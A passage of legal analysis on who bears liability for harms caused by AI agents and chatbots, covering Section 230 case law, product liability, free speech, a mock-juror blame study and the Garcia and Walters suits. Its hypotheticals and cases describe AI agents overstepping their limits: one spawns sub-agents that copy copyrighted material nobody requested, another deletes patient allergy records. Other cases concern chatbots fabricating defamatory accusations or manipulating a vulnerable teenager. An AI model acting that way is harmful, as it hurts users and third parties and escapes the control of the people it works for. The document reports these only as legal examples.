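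### When the AI agent acts and no user chose the harm

In the violence suits, a company can point to a human wrongdoer, but it can't do that when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody requested. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats them as property. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

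Mukherjee and Chang conclude that an AI agent's autonomy shields the people behind it from liability. They propose that courts use the agent's observable features as evidence about those people. Courts would infer intent from how the agent pursues goals, foresight from its ability to predict consequences, and reasonable care from its safeguards.

The gap they describe is widest in areas of law that require a deliberate act or actual knowledge, including parts of copyright law, and much narrower in negligence. Suppose a clinic asks Parley Inc.'s agent to free up storage space, the agent deletes the allergy records, and a patient has a severe reaction to a drug. Legally, a malfunctioning machine does not make a free choice, any more than failing brakes do, so its action should not count as a superseding cause. The patient may therefore have an easier case on this point than the families in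 Florida.

Parley Inc. would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but courts usually ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. After the agent break-ins of 2026, a developer will find it hard to argue that unauthorized actions by agents are unforeseeable. The patient's larger problem may be choosing whom to sue, because Parley Inc. may have built the agent on another company's model, and the clinic gave the agent permission to delete files. If the clinic lost only money, it would have to rely on its contract, because negligence law generally does not cover purely financial losses.

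### Whom mock jurors blame

If such a case reaches trial, the jury may have to divide the fault by percentage among the people and companies involved, but it can't assign any to the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise give the system.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans online for a study published in November 2026. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

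Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Participants assigned the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable responses. They blamed it more often for the leaked manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%).

Three participants who gave identical answers about the manuscript show how differently people then moved that blame.

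| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A assigned all of the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. Participant B increased everyone's share proportionally. Participant C increased the victim's and user's shares but reduced the company's. In most states, a victim's award falls by her own share of the fault, so on a $100,000 injury, Participant C's revision would cost the victim $15,000.

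When the AI was excluded, some of its fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 responses (73%) that had blamed it. That figure treats Participant A's answer as correct, which is debatable. If proportional scaling is the baseline, as in Participant B's answer, the victim or user received extra blame in 26 of 95 responses (27%). The lower figure is the better measure of a real shift, and those 26 responses are about 7% of all usable responses. Some of the movement may also be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no group that answered twice with the AI included.

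In the last phase, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect the award. Some learned of rules with a sharp cutoff, such as one that gives a victim nothing if she is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 responses under these rules crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the award, and otherwise repeated the same explanation.

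Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect everything the two owe from whichever can pay. This would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim. The participants read one paragraph per accident and never discussed it with anyone, while real jurors hear lawyers explain who controlled the system. A good lawyer could probably persuade many jurors to answer like Participant A.

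### Carelessness that has hurt nobody

Negligence law requires damage. If Parley Inc. releases its chatbot without testing it and by luck nobody follows its bad advice, no one has a negligence claim, however reckless the release was. Some states make a limited exception for people exposed to toxic substances, who can recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill.

The usual defense of this rule is that liability for accidents already gives companies a reason to be careful. This works if the company can pay for the accident. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $500 million, a twentieth as much. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove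 the risk. Its expected liability is even lower if the disaster would kill most of the people who could sue.

Courts could instead charge companies for the risk itself. In the illness example, each user faces an extra 5 in 100,000 chance of becoming ill. If an illness costs $1 million, that risk is worth $50. Paying $50 to each of 20 million users would cost the company $1 billion, which equals the cost of the 1,000 extra cases. Nobody would have to prove who became ill because of the chatbot. But the people who become ill would also get only $50, and if they could sue again later, the company would pay twice.

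The method also requires an estimate of the risk. Epidemiologists can provide one for a common illness, but a jury pricing the risk of an AI disaster would have no better figures than a judge deciding standing. Everyone on Earth would also be a potential plaintiff. These are strong reasons to let legislatures and regulators price catastrophic risk, if they are willing to.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a compromise. When an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the victim would sue over that injury, and the court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The case would still involve a plaintiff with an actual injury, and developers would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophes whose damages they could never pay. However, the size of that risk would still be uncertain, and the proposal depends on a smaller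 accident happening first.

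## Section 230: when the law shields a company from liability for content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives online services a defense against lawsuits over content that someone else supplied. Because of it, a plaintiff can lose even with a real injury, a detailed complaint and good evidence of causation. The defense has ended many suits against social media companies, but a company whose chatbot writes its own answers will have trouble using it.

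### The text and the three-part test

Under the central sentence of Section 230, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a single post can have more than one.

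Congress was reacting partly to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York case. An anonymous user of Prodigy's online bulletin boards accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Because Prodigy removed some offensive posts, the judge treated it as the publisher of the ones it left up. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. Legislators wanted companies to filter more, mainly because children could easily find pornography online, according to Gupta Wessler's *Flannery v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a brief for victims of a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York.

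The Ninth Circuit later turned the sentence into a test. To use the defense, a company must show that:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker;
3. someone else provided the information.

The company has the burden of proof, but a judge can dismiss a case at the start if the complaint's allegations satisfy all three parts. Congress excluded some areas of law from Section 230, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. OpenAI therefore can't use Section 230 against the authors and publishers who accuse it of infringing their copyrights.

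### From bulletin boards to recommendation algorithms

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and included Kenneth Zeran's phone number in them. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, got death threats and complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

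The Buffalo victims' lawyers argued that Section 230 should not protect knowing misconduct. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested something similar in 2020, pointing out that bookstores had long been liable for material they knew to be unlawful. But most appeals courts have followed *Zeran*.

The three-part test comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), which also limited the defense. A man had posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend, Cecilia Barnes, with nude photographs and her work contact details. A Yahoo executive allegedly promised to have the profiles removed, but they stayed up for weeks. The Ninth Circuit held that Barnes couldn't sue Yahoo for carelessly leaving them up, because removing posts is a publisher's job. But she could sue over the broken promise, because a promise can create a legal duty for anyone, whether or not they are a publisher.

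A service can also lose protection by helping to make the content unlawful. The website in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) required people looking for a roommate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover these questions because the company had "materially" contributed to the alleged discrimination. It did cover a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. (Four years later the company won anyway, because the court decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.)

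*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) created another way around the defense. Snapchat let users display their current speed on a photo or video. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at more than 110 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened this feature. Parents of two of them sued, alleging that the feature encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap over how it designed the app, and Snap could have removed the feature without changing anything its users had posted.

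Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to sympathetic users. Two of the three judges thought that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that Facebook doesn't stop being a publisher because its software does this well. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed because he thought Facebook communicates its own message when it suggests a friend or a group.

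In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the case about the girl who died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", the Third Circuit took a view close to Katzmann's. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's selection of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit therefore concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not information from someone else.

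That reasoning is too broad. Every service selects content, even if it only deletes spam, so if selection were enough to make posts the service's own speech, Section 230 would protect very little. The Third Circuit narrowed its reasoning somewhat by suggesting that the outcome might differ for a video the girl had searched for.

The Fourth Circuit sided with the platforms in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes courts as still divided over highly personalized recommendations. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief by a free-speech group at Columbia University, proposes a compromise based on *Roommates.com*, under which Section 230 would protect a recommendation unless it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

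### When a company hosts someone else's post

Suppose Ellen Marsh got her bad advice from a person on a health forum that Parley Inc. also runs. A stranger called Dale writes there that anyone can safely stop taking blood thinners after a month. Marsh reads this, stops taking hers and has a stroke.

Her claim against Parley Inc. would almost certainly fail because the forum is an online service, she wants to hold the company responsible for publishing the post, and Dale wrote it. Under *Zeran*, she would lose even if another user had reported the post a week earlier. She could sue Dale instead, but she would have to find him, and she could collect damages only if he had money.

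Marsh might try to avoid the problem by suing over the forum's "report" button instead of the post. Parents who monitor dangerous videos tried this in *Bogard v. TikTok Inc.*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They had reported videos to TikTok and YouTube, including some of choking challenges, and said the companies found violations in fewer than 5% of them. They argued that the automated reporting tools were defective products.

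The judge asked where the companies' alleged duty came from and what it would require them to do. The parents wanted the tools to decide more accurately which videos broke the rules. That would have required the companies to remove more videos, which is publishing. The judge contrasted this with a 2025 Ninth Circuit case in which the plaintiffs said Twitter had made child sexual abuse material too hard to report. Twitter could have fixed its reporting system without reviewing any posts, so Section 230 did not bar that claim.

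The *Bogard* suit ended in December 2025. The judge had already found that every claim failed without Section 230 or the First Amendment, although Hughes (2025), in *Case alleging Google, TikTok used faulty moderation tools dismissed by US judge*, gave those as the reasons the suit ended. The parents had identified no duty that the companies owed them, and none alleged relying on the companies' more specific promises to review reports and remove harmful videos. With a better complaint about those promises, they might have avoided Section 230 as Barnes did.

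### When an algorithm recommends it

Now suppose the forum's app sends Marsh a notification about Dale's post because she has been reading about side effects. Her claim would probably fail under *Force* but might survive under *Anderson*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Parley Inc.'s home state, has generally protected recommendation tools that treat all content alike. It also ruled for Meta in a suit by two Rohingya women who allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar. The women have asked a larger group of the court's judges to reconsider, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

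The Buffalo suits tested the same question in state court. In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people and wounded three other people at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and relatives filed four lawsuits, alleging that social media companies had helped radicalize him by designing their services to be addictive and to promote extreme content. In 2024 a trial judge refused to dismiss the claims. New York's Appellate Division, an intermediate appeals court, reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

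The vote was three to two, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. The majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. It rejected *Anderson* and warned that without Section 230, platforms would face practically unlimited liability for what they recommend.

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*), but largely avoided the question about algorithms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the majority applied Section 230 only to Discord, 4chan, and Twitch and its owner, Amazon, because the complaints hadn't identified any addictive features of those services. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit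 failed on proximate cause, because the majority thought Gendron's crime was so extraordinary that it broke the connection between the companies' designs and the deaths.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, a member of the majority, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. Halligan voted to dismiss because the design had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then planned and carried out the murders himself. The majority also limited its ruling on causation to cases like this one, in which the addictive features did not harm the plaintiffs directly.

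A lawyer for one family told Peltz that they were considering their options. The US Supreme Court is unlikely to revive the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit, because they failed under New York state law on causation. OpenAI can cite the same reasoning in the suits over the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings, although a New York ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

### When generative AI improves it

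Dale might also type "stop blood thinners after a month, no problem" into the forum's AI writing tool, which turns this into three polished paragraphs and adds that most cardiologists agree. Parley Inc.'s software would then have written part of the post. Under *Roommates.com*, the company would keep its protection if the tool had only corrected Dale's spelling, because the dangerous advice would still be his. But the tool added the claim about cardiologists, and that claim may be what persuaded Marsh.

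Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco considered this kind of help in two rulings on March 24, 2026. Both cases involved advertisements on Meta's platforms for "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had bought worthless stock alleged that scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate text and images for ads promoting the stock. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea but the resulting "language is still the creation of Meta", according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

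The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whom scam ads falsely showed endorsing stocks. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had targeted and amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed their case because the scammers had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and Meta's tools for spreading ads were content-neutral.

*How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) notes that Seeborg let the *Suddeth* plaintiffs amend their complaint and suggests that they use *Bouck* as a guide. That advice is reasonable but may be hard to follow, because Meta knows which advertisers used its AI tools and the people in the ads usually don't. The plaintiffs would also have to connect the tool to their particular injury. If the tool only improved an ad's wording, the scammers were still the ones who stole the plaintiffs' faces, but Meta's contribution is much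 harder to deny if the tool generated the fake pictures.

Meta also told Seeborg that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. He called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to review them that way and couldn't use that choice to plead ignorance. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complains that Seeborg skipped a difficult question about when a company knows what its machines have processed. Goldman is right that the question deserves more thought, but a company shouldn't be able to claim ignorance just because it took people out of the process.

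In June, less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 statute that bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling publicly traded stock. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped write the false ads. Seeborg concluded that they were therefore suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock, which the statute forbids. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

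The statute applies to class actions and to suits on behalf of more than 50 people, so the breadth of the investors' case counted against them. An investor suing alone could have avoided this problem, but might not have found a lawyer willing to sue Meta over one person's losses.

### When the chatbot writes the answer itself

Marsh's actual suit involves only the chatbot's answer, with no Dale. Parley Inc. runs an online service, so it satisfies the first part of the test. It could also argue that Marsh is suing it as a publisher, though she could reply that, like the parents in *Lemmon*, she is suing over a dangerous design. The main dispute would be whether anyone else provided the chatbot's answer.

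The statutory definition favors Marsh. Parley Inc. is an information content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the answer, and nobody else wrote the sentence she read. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the members of Congress who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it doesn't protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing that year, though such remarks have no legal force. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also think the statute doesn't protect AI-generated falsehoods, as they discuss in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

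The lawyer Jess Miers argued the other side in 2023, saying that a chatbot resembles a search engine because it produces nothing until a user types something and depends on text that other people wrote. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Marsh's home state of Ohio, held that Section 230 protected Google from liability for a search result that made a man look as though he had been accused of indecency with a child. Google's software had created that false impression by cutting up someone else's page and running two court cases together.

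The comparison works only if the chatbot repeats what someone else wrote, so the defense would be more plausible for some kinds of output than for others. A newspaper reporter also learns from other people's writing, but those people aren't the authors of the reporter's articles. Typing a question doesn't make Marsh the author of the answer either.

| What the chatbot does | Main source of the harmful statement | Strength of the defense |
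|---|---|---|
| Quotes a health website accurately and links to it | The website | Fairly strong |
| Polishes a false rumor that the user typed in | The user | Uncertain |
| Summarizes the website but leaves out "only if your doctor agrees" | The chatbot | Weak |
| Answers a question with an invented fact | The chatbot | Very weak |

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answer, mainly because AI developers have seldom raised that defense. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google's AI systems had invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him, along with fake sources. Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or malice. It didn't argue Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of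 the motion that AI output can be defamatory. The judge denied the motion in July.

Quinn Emanuel found the same pattern in other early chatbot cases, which judges had mostly decided under ordinary rules on negligence, product liability and defamation. But OpenAI reportedly listed Section 230 as a defense in its November 2025 answer to the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. This doesn't show that OpenAI expects to win on Section 230, because defendants usually list every defense they might want so that they don't lose the right to use it later.

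Companies may have good reasons to hold back from using Section 230 as a defense. A loss in an appeals court would set a precedent against the whole industry, and a win might prompt Congress to act. The defense also conflicts with AI companies' argument in copyright cases that their chatbots create new text instead of copying books. A company making that argument won't want to tell another judge that the text came from someone else.

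Section 230 would be harder to apply to chatbots that combine the work of a company and its users. Character.AI lets people design their own characters. If a user writes instructions for a fake doctor who tells patients to stop their medicines, and the company's model then generates this advice for Marsh in new wording, the user and the company have both contributed to it. Under *Roommates.com*, the company's contribution would probably be enough to remove its protection, but its argument for immunity would be much stronger than if its own staff had designed the character.

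### Bills in Congress

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the Section 230 defense for claims involving an online service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill would have changed little for chatbots, which probably lack protection already. It would mainly have affected platforms that host other people's posts. If Dale had written every word of his bad advice but used the forum's AI tool to add a picture of a pill bottle, Marsh could have argued that her claim involved generative AI and that Parley Inc. had therefore lost its protection for the whole post. A narrower bill could remove protection only for the part the AI system wrote, which is roughly what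 Seeborg did in *Bouck* without a new statute.

More recent proposals go beyond this question. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal product-liability law. That December, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

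### Why the defense matters more to platforms

Hardly any broad suits against AI developers have been dismissed because of Section 230. Tamlyn Hunt lost on standing, for example, and the judge in the privacy case *Cousart* couldn't follow the complaint. Repealing the statute would not have saved either case. Accounts that give it a larger role usually count recommendation algorithms as AI, as Yu and Hutson did with *Force v. Facebook*.

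Section 230 remains a powerful defense for platforms, but it became less useful in August 2026. After Meta failed to end the social media addiction cases, the Ninth Circuit refused to let it appeal immediately because Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Platforms must therefore wait until the end of a case to appeal, as most defendants do.

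Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage that the statute's main benefit had always been to end bad cases as early as possible. His concern about cost is reasonable, especially for small websites that can't afford a trial. But the ruling didn't stop trial judges from dismissing cases. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September a federal judge in California used Section 230 to dismiss, with leave to amend, a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store. The plaintiffs had tried to sue over Google's advertising of the store as safe rather than over the apps themselves.

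The app store ruling could matter to AI companies that distribute other people's systems. For example, the father whose savings a scammer stole with a cloned voice might sue the website that offered the voice model for download. The website could argue, as Google did, that it only hosted what someone else had made. If that argument succeeded, the father would have to sue whoever built the model, who might be anonymous or abroad.

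## Free speech and product liability: how courts classify chatbot output

Section 230 probably won't help Parley Inc., because the company would struggle to persuade a judge that someone else wrote the answer Ellen Marsh read. But it could argue that the answer is speech, which the First Amendment protects, while Marsh would argue that the chatbot is a defective product. The judge's choice between these descriptions can decide the case, because people who sue over protected speech usually lose, often on a motion to dismiss, even if the speech did damage. Someone injured by a defective product, however, can win without proving that its maker was careless.

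### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company must pay for injuries its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Most such claims over software allege a design defect, meaning that the product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs often also claim that the company failed to warn users about a risk it knew or should have known about.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit over ChatGPT. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative.

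Suppose people ask the chatbot Parley a million questions a year about blood thinners. It answers 9% of them unsafely, and one unsafe answer in 10,000 leads to a stroke, causing nine strokes a year. A filter that refers risky questions to a pharmacist would cut the unsafe share to 2% and the strokes to two. If each stroke costs $1 million, the filter prevents $7 million of harm. If the filter costs $3 million, including the inconvenience to users whose good answers it blocks, Parley is defective without it.

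Asking whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits is close to asking whether the company was careless, and many lawyers doubt that the two questions differ much. But Marsh would not have to show what the engineers knew. In California, under a 1978 ruling, she might only have to show that the design caused her injury. The company would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

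### Why judges kept ideas and words out of product law

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's cover and pages were a product but its ideas were not. It worried that authors would stop writing about anything risky if they had to pay for every honest mistake. The court distinguished earlier cases that had treated faulty aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

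The First Amendment leads to similar results. It restricts only the government, but the Supreme Court has treated damages awards as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), because courts enforce them. In 1988 a California appeals court used the First Amendment to reject a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. The court found no incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

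Incitement, fraud and defamation are not the only exceptions to First Amendment protection. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, had just turned 14 when he started using Character.AI in the spring of 2023. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that his mental health soon declined severely. He allegedly fell in love with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts that a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media, and his parents took away his phone. He found the phone five days later and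 told the character he would come home to her. He killed himself moments afterwards, in February 2024.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to pass themselves off as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025). She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

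Character Technologies compared the plaintiff's case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company also argued that product liability law doesn't cover services or intangible ideas, and that it had no legal duty of the kind she alleged. Google argued that the app contained none of its components.

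Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. On speech, she accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reported. She thought the company had listed other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. In her view, they had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", a phrase that Courthouse News quotes. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system that generates a chatbot's text.)

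Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned flaws in the app itself, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360 quotes her order. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. She linked them to the harm by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is enough at the motion-to-dismiss stage, but it is a loose test, because nearly everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of how someone designed it. A judge who applied the test literally could treat almost any claim about a chatbot's ideas as a product claim.

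Conway also kept Google in the case as a possible component maker. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that Garcia had alleged Google invented the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Google could also be liable for aiding the wrong, because its employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into the text chatbots produce. Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* on the ground that Google had tailored its cloud services to this one customer. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google or the start-up might have fixed the problem after 2021. But a judge couldn't consider evidence of that yet.

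The claims for negligence and failure to warn also survived. Conway dismissed all claims against Alphabet, and she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

The free-speech group FIRE urged immediate appellate review in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that early rulings on a new medium have long-lasting effects. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. The parties told her on January 7, 2026 that they had settled, and she closed the case, so no appeals court reviewed what she had said about speech or products. The last substantial dispute was over fees. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected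 a law firm's claim to a share of them because the firm's own records contradicted it.

### The right to receive speech

The company's strongest argument relies on the rights of its users, not those of the chatbot. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda mailed from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign senders. By the same reasoning, chatbot users may have a right to receive text that no person wrote.

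Without that right, the government could require chatbots to give only its view of a political question. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports FIRE's example of a rule that lets chatbots recognize only two genders. This is a serious objection to holding that chatbot output isn't speech.

AI companies can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. By analogy, a developer also makes editorial choices when it trains its chatbot to be polite or to avoid certain topics.

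However, the majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, asking whether a person makes any expressive choice when a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI tool. Conway relied on that opinion, which Goldman calls "a slender reed" because it isn't binding law.

Garcia's lawyers argued that output isn't speech unless a human intended to communicate a message. They cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. The court doubted that a cat has free-speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. The scholars Austin and Levy make a more developed version of the argument, that people speak only when they know what they have said. A developer does not know which words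 its model will produce for a particular user.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a model's output does reflect human intentions, those of the many people who choose its training goal, training data, safeguards and audience. Hilbert uses this argument to hold those people responsible, but a company could use it to claim free speech protection. If developers' choices shape the output enough to make them liable for it, those choices may also make it partly their expression.

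Goldman is probably right that strings of words are speech and that the real question is whose speech they are, but that doesn't mean every suit over them must fail. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld a woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defense. A company whose chatbot did the same should not have a better defense than she did. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees a higher barrier to such suits. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* suggests that if the output is protected, most injury claims would fail unless plaintiffs could prove incitement.

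The right to receive speech is a better defense against the court orders that broad suits usually seek than against damages, because those orders would affect other users. An award to one family makes a company pay for what happened to one user. Garcia also wanted a court order that would have fundamentally changed how the chatbots converse with everyone, and the company argued that this would violate other users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

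### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. The summary wrongly described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that Judge Tracie Cason denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in a one-page order in January 2024. She granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025.

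By then Cason had evidence that users had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and that Riehl had admitted he didn't believe the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes. She held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. She also held that Walters, a public figure, couldn't prove actual malice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

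The First Amendment's actual-malice rule gave Walters more to prove but did not end his case at the start. He also did not need to show that ChatGPT was a product, because defamation law has always applied to words. OpenAI won because the reader in this case doubted ChatGPT's summary, so the ruling would help the company less against someone whose employer had read such a summary and believed it.

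Google relied on *Walters* when Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware over false accusations by its AI systems. The Delaware Superior Court found the comparison premature, since Google's warnings weren't in the complaint and there had been no discovery. Starbuck also said he had twice written to Google's legal department before the statements at issue appeared, whereas Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what Riehl would be told.

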